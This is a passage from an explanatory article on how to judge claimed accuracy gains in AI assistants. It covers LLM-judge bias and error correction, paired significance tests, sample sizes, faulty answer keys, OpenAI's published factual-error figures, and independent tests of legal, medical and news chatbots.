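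Even a real fall in the share of supported claims wouldn't prove Onweller and colleagues' proposal that extra sources overloaded the models. A model that searches more may write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. It may also write longer passages before each citation, which would create more failures under the pairing rule. The number of supported claims can also rise while the rate falls, since 80% of 10 claims is 8 and 17% of 120 claims is about 20.

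The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. Models from the three large providers made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test. If those are calls per report, GPT-5.4 should have scored about as low there as it did at the higher call limits in the other experiment. Instead it scored 48%, higher than at any limit of ten calls or more, so the choice of questions or the instructions probably affected the scores too.

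### Biases of automatic judges

A judge that compares two answers may prefer the one it reads first (position bias), the longer one (verbosity bias), or one written by itself or a related model (self-preference bias). Brindle can reduce position bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. It can reduce self-preference bias by using a judge from a different provider. *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't give enough information to tell whether its judge was related to any of the 14 models.

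A judge that checks one claim at a time can't be biased by presentation order, but its verdict may still depend on how the developer words its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures this by comparing a judge's agreement with itself across two equivalent wordings to its agreement when the same wording is repeated. Self-agreement alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that answers "yes" to everything nearly always agrees with itself.

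It is more informative to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels and report separately how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this, with confidence intervals that group results from the same question.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is S, the judge passes 0.90S + 0.20(1 − S) of all claims. If it passes 80%, solving for S gives

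S = (0.80 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60/0.70 ≈ 86%.

Of 1,000 claims, about 857 would be supported and 143 unsupported. The judge would pass 771 of the supported claims and 29 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 800.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In general,

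true share = (observed share + r − 1)/(a + r − 1),

where a is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and r is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

This judge's score is too low when more than two thirds of claims are supported and too high when fewer are. For example, a score of 45% corrects to 36%. If Onweller's judge had the same error rates, the corrected range for the large providers' models would be 27–81% instead of 39–77%.

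But the same error rates can't fully explain GPT-5.4's 17% with 150 calls. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims should pass about 20% even if no claim has support, so the formula estimates that an impossible −5% of claims are supported. The actual judge was probably stricter in this case, although the three-point difference could be due to chance.

### What 75 labels can establish

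Brindle would have to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Suppose people label 75 claims and find 50 supported and 25 unsupported. The judge passes 45 of the 50 and rejects 20 of the 25, so its rates are the same 90% and 80%. It then scores 1,000 other claims and passes 800.

Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from both sets of claims. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

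[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − S)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + S² a(1 − a)/m₁]/(a + r − 1)²,

where p is the observed share, n the number of claims that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled. With Brindle's numbers, the square root is 0.057, and the 95% interval is 86% ± 11 points, or 74% to 97%. A version that Lee and colleagues adjust for small samples gives 75% to 100%. So the shop can't tell whether a quarter of its claims are unsupported or almost none.

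Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 supported claims that people labelled, so running the judge on a million claims would still leave an interval of about ±10.7 points. With four times as many labels in both groups, the interval would shrink to about ±6 points.

Brindle might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If people labelled 75 randomly chosen claims and found 86% supported, the interval would be about ±8 points, narrower than the one from the corrected score. Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With a better judge or an easier task, the corrected score can have the narrower interval.

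The correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing. Its denominator, a + r − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that only guesses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a J of 0.05 for a judge of code correctness. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the observed score by 20, while the factor for Brindle's judge is about 1.4.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled claims as on the new ones. It allows the share of supported claims to differ between the two sets, but if the new claims are harder to judge, the correction can be wrong by more than its interval suggests.

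### Why each system needs its own check

The same assumption often fails when a team compares two systems. Suppose 80% of the claims from each of Brindle's assistants, old and new, are supported. The judge passes 90% of supported claims from either assistant. It rejects 80% of the old assistant's unsupported claims but only 50% of the new one's, because the new one paraphrases its sources more closely before adding an invented detail.

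| | Old assistant | New assistant | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Judge's raw score | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Corrected with the old assistant's error rates | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| Corrected with each assistant's own rates | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Using one set of error rates for both makes the false gain larger. The gain disappears in the last row, but only because the example assumes that Brindle knows the rates exactly.

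*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example using biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from one LLM judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimate close to zero, but its interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

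Another method, PPI++, adjusts each model's score using the gap between human and judge labels on that model's own answers. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so Fiedler advises seriously doubting any estimate from such a judge.

The problem can arise even when only the wording of the prompts differs. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then sent follow-up prompts that either asked for reconsideration or applied pressure. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was a respectable 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt.

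Those extremes are one error in 38 responses and seven in 21 (the study labelled only 48 responses per prompt), and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates. A comparison on 300 matched cases provides stronger evidence. According to the scorer, expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. The reference labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7 points higher, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8 for the gap. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study shows that two automatic raters can disagree about a comparison, but not which one a person would agree with.

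Crayton also tried to correct a different comparison, using separate error rates estimated from the 48 labelled responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but its interval ran from −15 to +20. Seventy-five labels shared between Brindle's two assistants would give a similarly wide interval. To detect a gain of a few points with the judge, the shop would need several hundred human labels for each assistant, ideally on answers to the same questions.

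## Deciding whether a claimed gain is real

Suppose Brindle's engineers say a new version of the assistant makes "25% fewer errors", and the shop's manager has to decide whether to release it. Before looking at any statistics, she needs to know what the engineers counted and what they compared it with.

### What "25% fewer errors" could mean

She should first ask which kind of error has become less common. The engineers may have counted false claims, answers with at least one false claim, or only mistakes that cost a customer money. If each claim has a 1.6% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 12% of answers with eight claims contain an error, compared with about 9% of answers with six. The assistant could therefore give about a quarter fewer faulty answers just by making fewer claims in each.

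The number of faulty answers a change prevents depends on the original error rate and the total number of answers, as well as the percentage reduction. A fall in the error rate from 12% to 9% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% are both 25% reductions. Over 50,000 answers a month, the first prevents 1,500 faulty answers and the second prevents 50.

The baseline can change the result just as much. The news site Aigazine reports figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, the technical report that OpenAI published with the model. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

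| Share with errors | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Cut against GPT-5.1 | Cut against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% | 27% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% | 21% |

OpenAI could truthfully have advertised anything from 21% to 47% fewer errors. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of the gain over GPT-5.1 only reversed that decline.

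The manager should then ask who wrote the questions and who or what scored the answers. Engineers who write their own test tend to include the problems they have just fixed, and an automatic judge may make different mistakes on each version's answers. She should also ask how many questions each version declined, since declining more questions can reduce errors even if the answers are no more reliable.

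The last things to check are length, cost and delay. If the new version reasons for 20 seconds and the old one took four, a fair comparison would give the old version the same time, or run it several times and use its most common answer. If the old version then makes as few errors, Brindle could have got the same gain by changing a setting. OpenAI addressed this in an earlier card for GPT-5.6 by reporting scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

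### Both versions on the same 500 questions

Suppose the answers satisfy the manager, and she has both versions answer the same 500 customer questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 420 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 35 | 25 |

The old version made 60 errors and the new one 45, which is indeed 25% fewer. The versions were both right or both wrong on 445 questions, so only the other 55 are evidence of which is better. The update fixed 35 of those and introduced errors on 20. If the versions were equally good, each of the 55 would be as likely to be a fix as a new error.

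McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would then be:

(35 − 20)²/(35 + 20) = 225/55 ≈ 4.09.

This gives a p-value of about 0.04, so two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. But the test approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve, and a common correction for this subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 196/55 ≈ 3.56 and a p-value of about 0.06. The manager should decide whether to use the correction before seeing the results, and shouldn't put much trust in a gain that is significant only without it.

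An interval is more useful than a verdict. The error rate fell by 3 percentage points, and the approximate 95% interval is

3 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(55 − 15²/500)/500 ≈ 3 ± 2.9,

or 0.1 to 5.9 points. In relative terms, the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 43% fewer errors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. The same questions are usually hard for both versions, so comparing the versions question by question removes much of the noise. Treating Brindle's two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give an interval of −0.8 to 6.8 points, which includes zero.

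The totals of 60 and 45 are not enough to calculate the paired interval. It would be 1.5 to 4.5 points if the update had fixed 15 questions and broken none, but −1.0 to 7.0 points if it had fixed 60 and broken 45. The engineers should therefore publish how many questions the update fixed and how many it broke. Somebody should also read the 20 new errors, because a few false promises of refunds could outweigh many small fixes.

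The table also shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose the engineers had tested the new version only on the 60 questions the old version got wrong. It fails 25 of those, so they could have announced 58% fewer errors. A test built from an old system's known failures leaves out every question the old system got right and the new one gets wrong.

### How many questions are enough

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ at the usual 5% significance level:

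n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question. In Brindle's test v is about 0.109, so detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 950 questions. Miller's own example needs 969, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. With 500, Brindle would detect a true gain of 3 points only about half the time. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take roughly 8,600 questions.

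A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it detects. With 500 questions, a measured gain must be at least about 2.9 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 1.5 points, any significant measured gain will be nearly twice that or more.

The usual confidence intervals are unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If an assistant gets all 20 questions right on a test, the usual formula gives an interval of 100% ± 0, while an alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 84% to 100%.

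Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which can give the probability that one model is better, for comparing two models on a small test. If Brindle starts by treating every possible split of the changed questions as equally likely, the 35 fixes and 20 new errors give the new version about a 98% chance of being better. If most of the shop's updates make no difference, that starting assumption makes the figure too high. Even if the new version is better, the improvement may be small.

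### Related questions and repeated runs

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose Brindle's 500 questions are really 100 questions in five wordings each. An assistant that finds the outdated policy for one wording will probably find it for the others, so the shop has less evidence than it seems. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large and the interval widens to between −1.3 and 7.3 points. The 500 questions are then worth about 227 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the margin of error three times as large.

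The problem is worst when a test draws on very few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on math problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

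Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. For a typical system, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. A team can estimate this loss of precision in advance from earlier systems' published results, and here results from three earlier systems were almost as useful as results from ten. Estimating the loss afterwards from the test itself works badly when the test has few sources, because there is little variation between sources to measure.

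Before crediting the update with 35 fixes, Brindle should also run the old version twice to see how much its results vary between runs. If 40 questions change, 20 in each direction, many of the 55 changes seen with the update are probably ordinary variation.

Averaging several runs per question makes a score more precise, but the benefit is limited. In an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An analysis that treats four answers to each of 500 questions as answers to 2,000 different questions will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

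Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. An assistant that would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at temperature zero, always get the first right and the second wrong. The test then measures a different system from the one customers use, and its score may depend even more on which questions happen to be included.

### Ten measures and one lucky result

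Suppose the engineers track ten independent measures, including accuracy, citation precision and delay, and the update changes none of them. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Half of these chance results would be declines, so the probability of at least one apparent improvement is about 22%. In practice, measures usually overlap, which lowers both figures. But if an announcement mentions only the measure that improved, readers still can't tell whether the gain is real or due to chance.

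The simplest protection is to name one main measure before the test and report all the others, whatever the results. If the engineers want to claim a gain on any of the ten measures, they can divide the 0.05 threshold by ten and require a p-value below 0.005, which Brindle's 0.04 would not meet.

Trying many versions causes the same problem. Suppose the engineers write 20 sets of instructions that are all equally good, and any two disagree on about as many questions as the old and new versions did. The best of the 20 would beat the average by about 2 points through luck alone. If they tested the winner on new questions, that advantage would disappear.

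### When the test itself creates the gain

A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data. An assistant with a search tool may also find the published answers during the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of their tasks, partly because the answers are then harder to look up online. But as Qiu's math problems show, ten variants of a task provide much less evidence than ten separate tasks. Brindle could write 100 new questions of similar difficulty and check whether the gain remains.

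The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which had faults such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing them generally raised the models' accuracy significantly. It also made the models look better calibrated, since confident right answers were no longer marked as mistakes. Comparing an old model's score on all 50 tasks with a new model's score on the remaining 26 would therefore appear to show progress even if the two models were identical.

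These faults are also common elsewhere, and they can remain after a benchmark is corrected. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review that found errors in 68 of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain questions into database queries. The benchmark's team released an update in November 2025 that changed 21 of the 68 tasks and left the other 47 as they were.

Faulty tasks also tend to be concentrated among those that look hardest. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of programming tasks in which 74% of the tasks a model never solved were judged to have tests that would reject correct solutions, compared with only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels for the same pool showed a similar gap (61% against 21%). As assistants approach the top of a benchmark, more of their remaining "errors" may therefore be errors in the answer key, and a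 further gain may come from learning to match the faulty key.

Reading the failed runs is one way to find these faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two language models the transcript, the written policy and the answer key for each failed airline run, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. But it told the models to stop if a run had passed, so this check couldn't find answer keys that accept wrong answers. This gap is serious because the audit of programming tasks judged at least 26% of the distinct solutions that passed its cleaned-up tests to be wrong.

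Brindle could make a similar mistake with its own answer key. If ten of the 500 expected answers still say "60 days" and someone corrects them between testing the old version and testing the new one, the correction could account for ten of the 15 fewer errors. Brindle needs to score both versions with the same key.

The questions may also have become easier. Suppose the assistant gets 26% of complicated questions and 6% of simple ones wrong. If 150 of 500 questions are complicated, it makes 60 errors. If only 75 of next month's 500 are complicated, it makes 45 errors, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

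The two versions may also run in different harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code around the model. Suppose the engineers let the old version search three times per question and the new one ten times. The extra searches alone could account for the fall from 60 errors to 45. The lower count may still accurately describe what customers will get, but it wouldn't show that the model itself had improved.

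A wrong setting can affect a score too. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A public log of such corrections makes later comparisons easier to trust.

### Finding the cause and confirming the gain

Brindle's new version adds a filter for outdated policies, a checker and a newer model. To find out which of them helped, the engineers can undo one change at a time and rerun the test. Researchers call this an ablation.

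| Version | Errors on 500 questions |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 45 |
| Without the date filter | 52 |
| Without the checker | 50 |
| With the old model | 45 |
| Without the filter and the checker | 60 |

Removing the filter adds seven errors and removing the checker adds five, but removing both adds 15. The filter and the checker seem to prevent some of the same errors, so when only one is missing, the other still prevents those. The newer model makes no visible difference, and Brindle might keep the old one if it is cheaper. However, differences of five or seven errors on a 500-question test could easily be due to chance, so the engineers would need more questions or repeated runs before relying on differences that small.

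A sealed test set can then confirm the total gain. Someone outside the team writes the questions and keeps them from the engineers until the new version is finished. The engineers then run the old and new versions on them once. If they look at the results, adjust the assistant and run the test again, the set is no longer sealed.

The sealed questions also mustn't be rewordings of ones the engineers have already used. Qiu made this mistake in his first analysis. He used separate templates for planning and checking, but some were easier and harder versions of the same original questions, and almost all the original questions in the planning set also appeared in the checking set. Correcting this barely changed his main result but noticeably changed a secondary one.

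Even a sealed set can differ from what customers ask, so the last step is a randomized trial on live traffic. As in a canary release, Brindle assigns customers to a version at random, but here it compares audited answers from the two groups. The groups ask different questions, so the shop loses the advantage of pairing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 9%, it would have to audit about 1,640 answers in each group, all from different customers. At four minutes per answer, the audit would take nearly 220 hours. The shop should also fix the length of the trial in advance, because stopping on the first day the result looks significant makes false gains much more likely.

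Live trials and prepared tests can disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous version. The decline was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its live experiments. It said it would investigate. The simulation may have been unrealistically hard, or such responses may be too rare in live traffic for an ordinary trial to detect a change.

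### OpenAI's figures for factual errors

OpenAI has claimed fewer factual errors with several releases. In August 2025 it said that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a 26% reduction, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). Responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%. Both figures compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so a headline could have used either. The baseline was easy to identify because OpenAI published a table matching each GPT-5 model with its predecessor.

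The August 2026 card makes a larger claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each of three sets of prompts. It also reports that the rate for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, was over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on one set and roughly 30% lower on the other two. The manager's questions apply to these claims too.

| Question | What OpenAI's text discloses | What it leaves open |
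|---|---|---|
| Fewer of what? | Claims with a factual error, and responses with at least one | How serious the errors were |
| Out of what? | Three sets of prompts | The number of prompts and claims |
| Against which baseline? | GPT-5.5 Instant | Which of its updates |
| On whose questions? | Fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | The prompts themselves |
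| Scored by whom? | A language model with web access | Which model, and how often people agreed with it |
| At what coverage, length, cost and delay? | Nothing for these prompts | All four |
| With what uncertainty? | Sol's gains were statistically significant | The test and the intervals |

The error rates appear only in a chart. OpenAI says it chose prompts on which models were likely to fail. This is the most important limit on the rates, because it means they don't describe ordinary use of ChatGPT.

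The choice of prompts could also have made the gain look larger. Conversations flagged by users of earlier models are collected failures of those models, like the 60 questions on which Brindle's new version seemed to make 58% fewer errors. But Sol reduced errors about as much on the fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI did not choose from users' complaints, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain most of the gain. A reduction of this size on all three sets is good evidence that Sol makes fewer factual errors on hard prompts. It doesn't show how much ordinary users benefit, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test without the prompts and the judge.

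The meaning of the figures also changed as others repeated them. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common, but its summary gives this as "about 68% fewer factual errors". These are different measures, because one response can contain several errors.

Claimed gains from successive releases can be combined only if the tests used the same prompts, judge and definition of an error. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*, OpenAI had credited GPT-5.5 Instant with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in internal tests. If the tests matched, a further 60% cut would leave 0.475 × 0.4 = 19% of the original errors.

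On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the default model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. So OpenAI could truthfully say either that the free model made fewer factual errors than in August or that its errors had increased since 7 October.

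The update's answers to health questions were about 12% shorter on average. If its other answers also got shorter, the share of responses with an error should have fallen slightly, all else equal, so the rise is harder to dismiss. The update's score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark also fell, from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about 1 point for the new score. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two were independent, the 95% interval for the decline is about 0.4 to 5.7 points. OpenAI again gave the factual error rates only in a chart, so readers can't tell exactly how much they rose. The company still deserves some credit for publishing six measures that all got worse.

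### What a credible claim must publish

- The definition of an error, and the number of errors and of claims or answers for each version
- The exact versions, settings and harnesses, with both versions tested on the same questions and scored with the same answer key
- Who chose the questions and how, with a sample of them
- The number of questions fixed and newly broken, and an interval that allows for related questions and repeated runs
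- Every measure the team planned to report, including any that got worse
- Who or what scored the answers, and how often it was wrong about each version
- The share of questions declined, the average answer length, the cost and the delay
- The result on a sealed test set or in a randomized live trial

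## What independent tests of assistants in use have found

Few developers publish that much about a claimed gain, so outsiders often have to test the finished product themselves. They ask the assistant their own questions and score the answers. They see roughly what a customer sees, including the search and the links, but they usually can't hold the version fixed, and the developer may change the product soon after they finish.

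### Legal research tools

The study by Magesh and colleagues, in which Lexis+ AI answered a question about a fictional judge, is still a good model for checking a vendor's claim. Legal publishers were selling research assistants as free of invented citations. In 2024, after registering their plan, the researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly cited a source as support.

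Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw assistant on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Searching a legal database evidently helped, but not nearly as much as the advertising suggested.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers. Thomson Reuters at first did not give the researchers access to the Westlaw assistant, so they tested its Practical Law tool. The company objected that this was the wrong product and then opened access, and the revised study added the 33% figure. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Both figures could be right, since the researchers had deliberately included questions likely to cause errors.

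In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers' score helps readers judge whether a 25% shortfall is alarming or normal. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and the scoring was different, so the result doesn't show how much their products have improved.

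### Medicine and news in 2025

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits medical answers into statements and checks each against the cited pages. The researchers ran it on 800 questions and seven models. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the pages they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who checked a sample of the program's results mostly agreed with them.

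In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong and rarely indicated uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The task tests whether a tool can tell the original article from a copy, which a citation depends on, although few people paste in a paragraph to find out where it came from.

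*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the largest test of the year. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. About 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

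In a smaller BBC test a few months earlier, 51% of answers had significant problems. In the BBC's part of the new study, 37% did. Some of that drop is probably real progress, but the questions changed between the two rounds. The graders were also journalists judging summaries of their own employers' work. They know the material well, but they may be stricter about attribution than a reader would be.

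### Same-day news in six languages

The most detailed test of 2026 so far is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Every day from 9 to 22 February, the researchers collected stories from six BBC services (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 150 five-option multiple-choice questions. Six chatbots with web search answered the same questions in parallel, giving 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions in total.

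A typical question was where the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia would take place. The wrong options included near misses, such as a slightly different number or a true statement about someone else. The team gave four of the models a separate test with false premises.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when the question had a false premise | False premises noticed |
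|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The models' scores on ordinary questions were impressive for events reported only hours before, though newer versions have since come out. With web search off, the models got only 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, so they were finding most of the remaining answers online.

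Multiple-choice options raise the assistants' scores, however. On 6 April the researchers asked a new day's questions both with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 22 points and Grok 4's by 13. If Grok's February score fell by as much, it would be about 82%. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them, but no person checked their grades.

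The team sent its questions through the developers' programming interfaces, with precise wording and the date included, although the paper describes its subject as the web products that the public uses. A hurried question typed into an app might get a worse answer.

### Why Hindi did worse

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues blame the search. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the models answered from English pages returned by the search, which gave 10–12%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

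Part of the gap may come from the test. The BBC's Hindi service runs more stories on local affairs, transport and education, topics on which the models did worse in every language. But Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared only education stories, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the whole gap. They also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search may favor English pages, and did not repeat the test from India.

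The models answered 1,497 questions wrongly across all languages. In 39% of these cases the search had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3%. Three language models classified the causes and assigned the same one in just over half the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. But it is clear enough that poor search results caused far more errors than misreading, which fits the advice to improve a weak search before anything else.

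Some of the errors are debatable. The answer key records what the BBC article said, so the test measures whether a model finds a particular source rather than whether its answer is true. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The accepted figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles, and the researchers acknowledge that it pointed to a different answer option. They still scored the item by the article, so a model that chose the option matching the accepted figure would be marked wrong even though it hadn't misinformed anyone.

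An answer with a link could still be wrong. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and came third. Six models are too few to establish whether citing and accuracy are related, but a buyer can't rank products' accuracy by how often they cite.

### Questions that contain a mistake

For the false-premise test, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One story described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were. One tempting but wrong option repeated the story's description of the victims word for word.

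GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude noticed 78 of the 100 mistakes but answered only 46 questions correctly, so at least 32 times it noticed the mistake and still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary chat, it might have told the user about the mistake and done no harm.

Grok shows the opposite pattern, answering correctly more often than it detected the errors planted in the questions. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its search being good enough to find the true facts even when it misses the error. That explanation doesn't fit well with their scoring, which seems to treat declining to answer as the correct response. Perhaps Grok sometimes chose "insufficient information" without identifying the error. The researchers call the results only suggestive, because the questions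 covered four days, one language and one way of planting errors.

Chatbots did much better with false premises of another kind in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected that premise, and on average they debunked about three-quarters of the stories.

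Propaganda may be easier to spot than a misremembered detail because people have already written about it. NewsGuard had fact-checks for these stories, and a chatbot could find similar ones online. Nobody publishes fact-checks for errors like applying a description of nine avalanche victims to the survivors.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most other tests leave out. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though this standard was generous to the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. The chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search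 engines listed them.

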